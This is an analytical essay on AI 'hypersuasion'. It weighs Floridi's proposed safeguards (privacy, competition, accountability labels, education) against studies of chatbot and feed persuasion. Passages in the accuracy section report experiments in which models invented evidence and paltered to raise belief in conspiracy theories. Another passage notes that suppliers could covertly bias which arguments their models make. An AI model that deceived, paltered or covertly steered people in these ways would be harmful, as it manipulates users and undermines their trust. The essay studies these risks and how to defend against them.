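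The Reddit posters had asked for arguments, and the book choosers had asked for a recommendation. AI seems to persuade well when people want help making up their minds, and badly when it has to interrupt them. This suggests that shoppers are easier for AI to persuade than the people political campaigns target. Floridi's less dramatic examples, in which AI suggests a film, a school or a diet, may therefore be stronger than his political ones, although we can't infer how people choose a school from how they choose a free book.

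### How small effects add up

If effects add up, stealth persuasion of a whole population produces as much total change as one open conversation with each of about 9% of its members (0.034 ÷ 0.36). Based on the yes-or-no question, the share is about 5% (1 ÷ 21). This second figure is rougher, partly because the 1 is rounded, and it counts only people who change sides.

If the city voting on the driving charge had 300,000 voters who all used the same chatbot, a shift of one percentage point would move 3,000 people to the other side. That would reverse the result if the margin were below 6,000. A rival campaign would need about 14,000 open conversations to move as many people. If it texted every voter and 1.7% replied, it would get 5,100 conversations and change about 1,070 minds, even if each conversation worked as well as Kalla's. The company that runs the chatbot could move almost three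 times as many people as the campaign, even with much weaker persuasion. This supports McKenna's concern about who owns the systems and Floridi's about scope.

The campaign also costs more than the price of generating text suggests. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful, but much smaller than the collapse in cost that both Floridi and McKenna describe. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to pay to reach them.

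All this multiplication starts from an estimated effect of 0.034, which is uncertain. If Kalla's groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would often produce a raw gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between them. Adjusting for people's earlier views reduces the noise, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger.

Floridi's best reply is that one policy over eight weeks is not lifelong exposure. People may talk to these systems for decades, about everything. Whether that matters depends on how quickly each shift fades:

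long-run shift = shift per eight weeks ÷ (1 − share of it left eight weeks later)

Chen and colleagues measured an effect of 0.363 scale points immediately after a chat about immigration and 0.206 five weeks later. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 40% would remain after eight weeks, and stealth persuasion would level off at 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, however long it continued.

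But the fading may slow down. Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15% of AI's effect after five to ten months, far more than steady decay at Chen's rate would leave. If that remainder never faded, each eight weeks would permanently add about 0.005 standard deviations, and ten years would add about 0.33, nearly as much as one open conversation. Nobody has measured whether repeated persuasion accumulates like this. People hear the other side and grow tired of familiar arguments, so 0.33 is probably too high for subjects that others are arguing about. It may be closer for subjects on which the chatbot is someone's only adviser.

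### Feeds that choose what people see

Chatbot experiments test only the half of Floridi's definition about systems that write. Tadepalli explicitly sets aside the other half, in which an AI that controls a platform manipulates its recommendations. Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle on a platform, because they are already scrolling.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day field experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down in participants' feeds. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by more than two points on a 100-point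 scale. The researchers found no difference between the parties.

Two points is much less than a persuasive chat achieves, but participants didn't have to hold a conversation or read an argument written for them. The experiment measured feelings about opponents rather than opinions on policy, so it bears most directly on Floridi's claim that selective exposure polarises people. It shows that ranking can polarise people, but not that X's ordinary ranking does, since the researchers deliberately promoted or buried hostile posts, whereas a platform may only be pursuing clicks. The same software could make people colder or warmer towards their opponents, which is roughly what Floridi means by a double-charged technology.

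## Whether Floridi's four safeguards would work

Floridi ends the May 2024 letter by saying that societies should respond to hypersuasion by protecting privacy, developing fair competition, making clear who is accountable, and providing good education and engagement. In the closing sentence, he doesn't give a separate reason for each safeguard, but he says they are for "preventing, minimising, and withstanding" the harm. A rule against collecting data might prevent some influence altogether, whereas a well-taught voter withstands influence that has already reached her. Floridi adds that the safeguards need laws, regulators and enforcement behind them, so he isn't leaving people to protect themselves.

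### Privacy

Privacy should help because tailoring persuasion requires data. A betting app can't time its bonus offer to a user's losing streak without data on the user's losses. In the October essay, Floridi wants individuals, or institutions acting for them, to control how AI systems use their data.

For chatbots, this safeguard looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the amount of information in a conversation seems to matter more than a profile of the user. If the law stopped the campaign against the driving charge from buying data about Marta, the chatbot would still ask what worries her, and she would still mention her mother. A partial rule may not achieve much either, since *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that AI can write messages to suit a person's psychological traits even with very little information. However, *On the conversational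 persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that micro-targeting has worked in various settings and that most scholars accept its power.

If AI persuades through the volume of what it says, limiting that volume might do more, as Hackenburg and colleagues' test of a slowed-down AI suggests. But such a limit would also make honest chatbots less useful, and few people would welcome slower, shorter answers.

Privacy is more likely to work as a safeguard against feeds. Marta's feed relied only on her behaviour, and without a record of the two clips she lingered over, it would have had no basis for showing her more shopkeepers. But people routinely agree to tracking in order to use a service. *Algorithmic seduction*, an article on AI in marketing, calls this the illusion of consent. It argues that rules about transparency and data protection do not address how influence works on people's attention and self-control,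 especially when they are vulnerable. Agreeing to tracking does not make a gambler any safer when he is betting late at night months later. A ban on sending offers during a losing streak would protect him better than another request for permission, and it would fit Floridi's remark that individuals need protecting, not their data.

### Fair competition

Floridi calls for fair competition "among actors", which could mean the campaigns that use persuasive AI or the companies that supply it. Competition between campaigns should help because their chatbots may partly offset each other's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

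Offsetting helps only if both sides have a reasonable case. In van der Linden's climate experiment, a misleading petition cancelled out the effect of a true message.

Equal access also does not reduce the suppliers' power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could favour one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose both sides in the city rent the same model at the same price, but its training makes it less likely to criticise official traffic forecasts. The campaign against the charge then gets less help from the model, and neither campaign may notice. Competition between suppliers would help, because a campaign that found one model unhelpful could rent another. It would help much less if all the suppliers trained their models to avoid the same arguments.

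Ari Deller proposes regulating how companies produce and deploy persuasive AI, together with technical work on "truth-aligned" systems. In response, McKenna doubts that regulation can cure market domination and considers these remedies too small for the problem Deller describes. Competition policy seems less open to this objection because it acts on the market itself. McKenna's diagnosis calls for remedies like breaking up a dominant firm or making it deal with rivals on fair terms.

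But McKenna's worry about volume raises a different problem for this safeguard. If every side uses AI, people may face more arguments than they could examine, which would overwhelm their vigilance. Competition might correct a one-sided supply of arguments while also increasing their number, because it tends to make products cheaper and more plentiful.

### Accountability and labels

Suppose the chatbot falsely tells Marta that patients' relatives will have to pay the charge. It would be hard to decide who is responsible, because the campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions, an AI company trained the model, and a consultancy may have put the two together. In his October essay, Floridi recognises this difficulty for AI in general, since developers, data scientists, users and even other AI systems can all affect what a system does. He suggests sharing responsibility among the people involved.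 He also thinks strict liability, which holds someone responsible without proof of fault, may need rethinking.

When several parties share responsibility, they can all easily avoid it. A sensible division would hold the campaign responsible for its instructions and for hiding its role, and the company responsible for what its model will do when a customer asks it to deceive.

Regulators can't rely on complaints from the people deceived. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Opponents and journalists can see a misleading leaflet and object to it, but nobody else sees Marta's chat. Someone would have to keep and inspect records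 of such conversations. Those records would contain people's political doubts and their families' medical appointments, which the privacy safeguard is meant to keep private.

Labels are a less intrusive way to make persuasion accountable. The European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated content to label it, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 proposed similar requirements.

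Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labels weaken persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about its author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points. Most participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

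Other research has found larger effects. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, as Gallegos and colleagues point out. They measured the change directly. But their test used single messages about policies on which few people had firm views, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering label than most laws would produce. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

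In the opposite experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* similarly found no evidence that a chatbot became less persuasive when researchers presented it as an implicitly human expert. If people respond mainly to facts and evidence, it makes sense that it matters little whether the author is a human or an AI.

Labels are still useful, because people may have a right to know what they are talking to whether or not it changes their minds. Marta already knows that she is talking to a machine, but not that opponents of the charge are paying for it. A label with that information might affect her quite differently.

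### Education

There is some evidence that telling people about a persuader's aims helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, in which some participants read a general warning about AI's potential to persuade before discussing politics with a chatbot. The second study also tested a more specific warning that disclosed which side the chatbot would take. In these studies, people who saw a warning were better protected against persuasion than people who didn't.

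The warnings draw on research on advertising and persuasion, which suggests that people resist more when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. This may be why warnings about a text's purpose help when labels saying that an AI wrote it don't. Requiring the campaign's chatbot to open by naming its sponsor and its position would therefore serve both accountability and education.

Longer training can also work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people played the part of a language model in training. It made AI less persuasive, but in ethical scenarios as well as unethical ones. The exercise also improved people's self-reported knowledge of AI without changing their trust in it, but neither knowledge nor trust predicted how far AI persuaded them. This suggests that the exercise doesn't work by increasing people's knowledge of AI.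 A school that taught pupils facts about AI and tested them on those facts could therefore be measuring something that doesn't protect them from persuasion.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It applies inoculation theory, which holds that people build resistance to manipulation by meeting it in a weakened form, as the body does to a disease through a vaccine. On this view, pupils need to experience AI getting things wrong, not just hear that it does. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it didn't cover. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users, so inoculation can at least reach many people.

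Broad protection has a drawback, however, because someone who has learned to resist every AI argument will also resist a chatbot's explanation of why she should finish her antibiotics. McKenna attributes a related dilemma to Deller, in which people are either not vigilant enough to resist persuasive AI arguments or so vigilant that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. The 15-minute exercise seems to move people some way towards rejecting both. If the technology is double-charged, as Floridi thinks, education ought to help people tell its good uses from its bad ones, and making them harder to persuade in general doesn't do that.

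Warnings also suit some kinds of hypersuasion better than others. A warning can go at the start of a political conversation, but it is harder to see where to put one in a video feed, or when an assistant mentions a policy once every two weeks while helping with something else.

### Requiring the model to be accurate

Floridi's safeguards mostly act on the people and companies around the AI system. Another approach is to restrict what the system itself will say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

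In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safety training raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

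In the third experiment, the model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory it was told to promote. This happened about 15% of the time, often because the model ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief then dropped by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary version's effect.

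It did this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as Daphne did to Charles. For example, a model can truthfully mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave the reader to connect those experiments with the trails behind aircraft. Checking individual claims would not catch this.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment's misleading conversations, participants learned that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. The participant with the aircraft theory ended at 10%. But the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and arranged for an immediate correction, which real deceivers don't do. The correction also came from an AI, so people who had learned to resist all AI persuasion would presumably benefit less from it.

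The fourth experiment is the most relevant to policy because it tested the restraint companies had built into their models, rather than an instruction that a persuader could delete. The researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three. Companies can evidently build this restraint into a capable model, and it is reasonable to hold them accountable when they don't.

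The same experiment offers some encouragement to those who hope rival persuaders will correct each other. Participants drafted a social media post before and after the chat, and the results suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points, whereas the pro-conspiracy conversations raised it by less than 9 points, whichever model was used.

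Competition for customers may not favour accurate models. In the first two experiments, participants thought the chatbot promoting the conspiracy theory was less adversarial than the one debunking it, and that it gave them more new information and stronger arguments. A company that adjusts its chatbot to improve users' ratings could make it more misleading without meaning to.

### Who decides what counts as acceptable

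Almost all the theories in these experiments were false, and a fact-checker could show it. Political questions are usually harder to settle, and McKenna's political argument applies to them. People could all agree that persuasive AI is acceptable when it argues for true conclusions, from true premises, with good intentions, and when people also hear the other side. They would still disagree about which systems met those conditions, because they disagree about what is true.

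McKenna gives the example of a new vaccine that has passed the required checks. Health officials need about 95% of people to take it, so they use a chatbot to persuade the hesitant. People who think the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks will consider this a responsible use of AI, but those who doubt it will see a government using a powerful machine to push a dangerous product, and may campaign against the chatbot as well as the vaccine. McKenna concludes that rules for persuasive AI won't settle such disputes and will give people something else to fight about.

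This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on whether the conclusion is true. But people can accept some rules without agreeing about the conclusion. A vaccine sceptic and a health official can both demand that a chatbot reveal who is paying for it, and neither wants the other's chatbot to cite a clinical trial that never took place. Checking whether a trial took place is much easier than deciding whether the vaccine is worth having. People who distrust each other have particular reason to want such rules, because each expects the other to cheat.

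The reply doesn't cover paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To judge whether true statements about side effects are misleading, a regulator has to decide what a fair picture would include, and the two sides disagree about that. The regulator may also be part of the government that runs the chatbot. A rule against invented evidence would probably win wide support but miss much of the harm. More of it would be caught by a rule against misleading selection, but that rule would provoke the disputes McKenna predicts.

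A law might avoid part of this trade-off by requiring a persuasive chatbot to give the opposing case, as its opponents would put it, whenever a user asks. Opponents could write that case themselves, so no official would have to decide who was right. This would help Marta if she thought to ask, but not someone who didn't realise there was another side.
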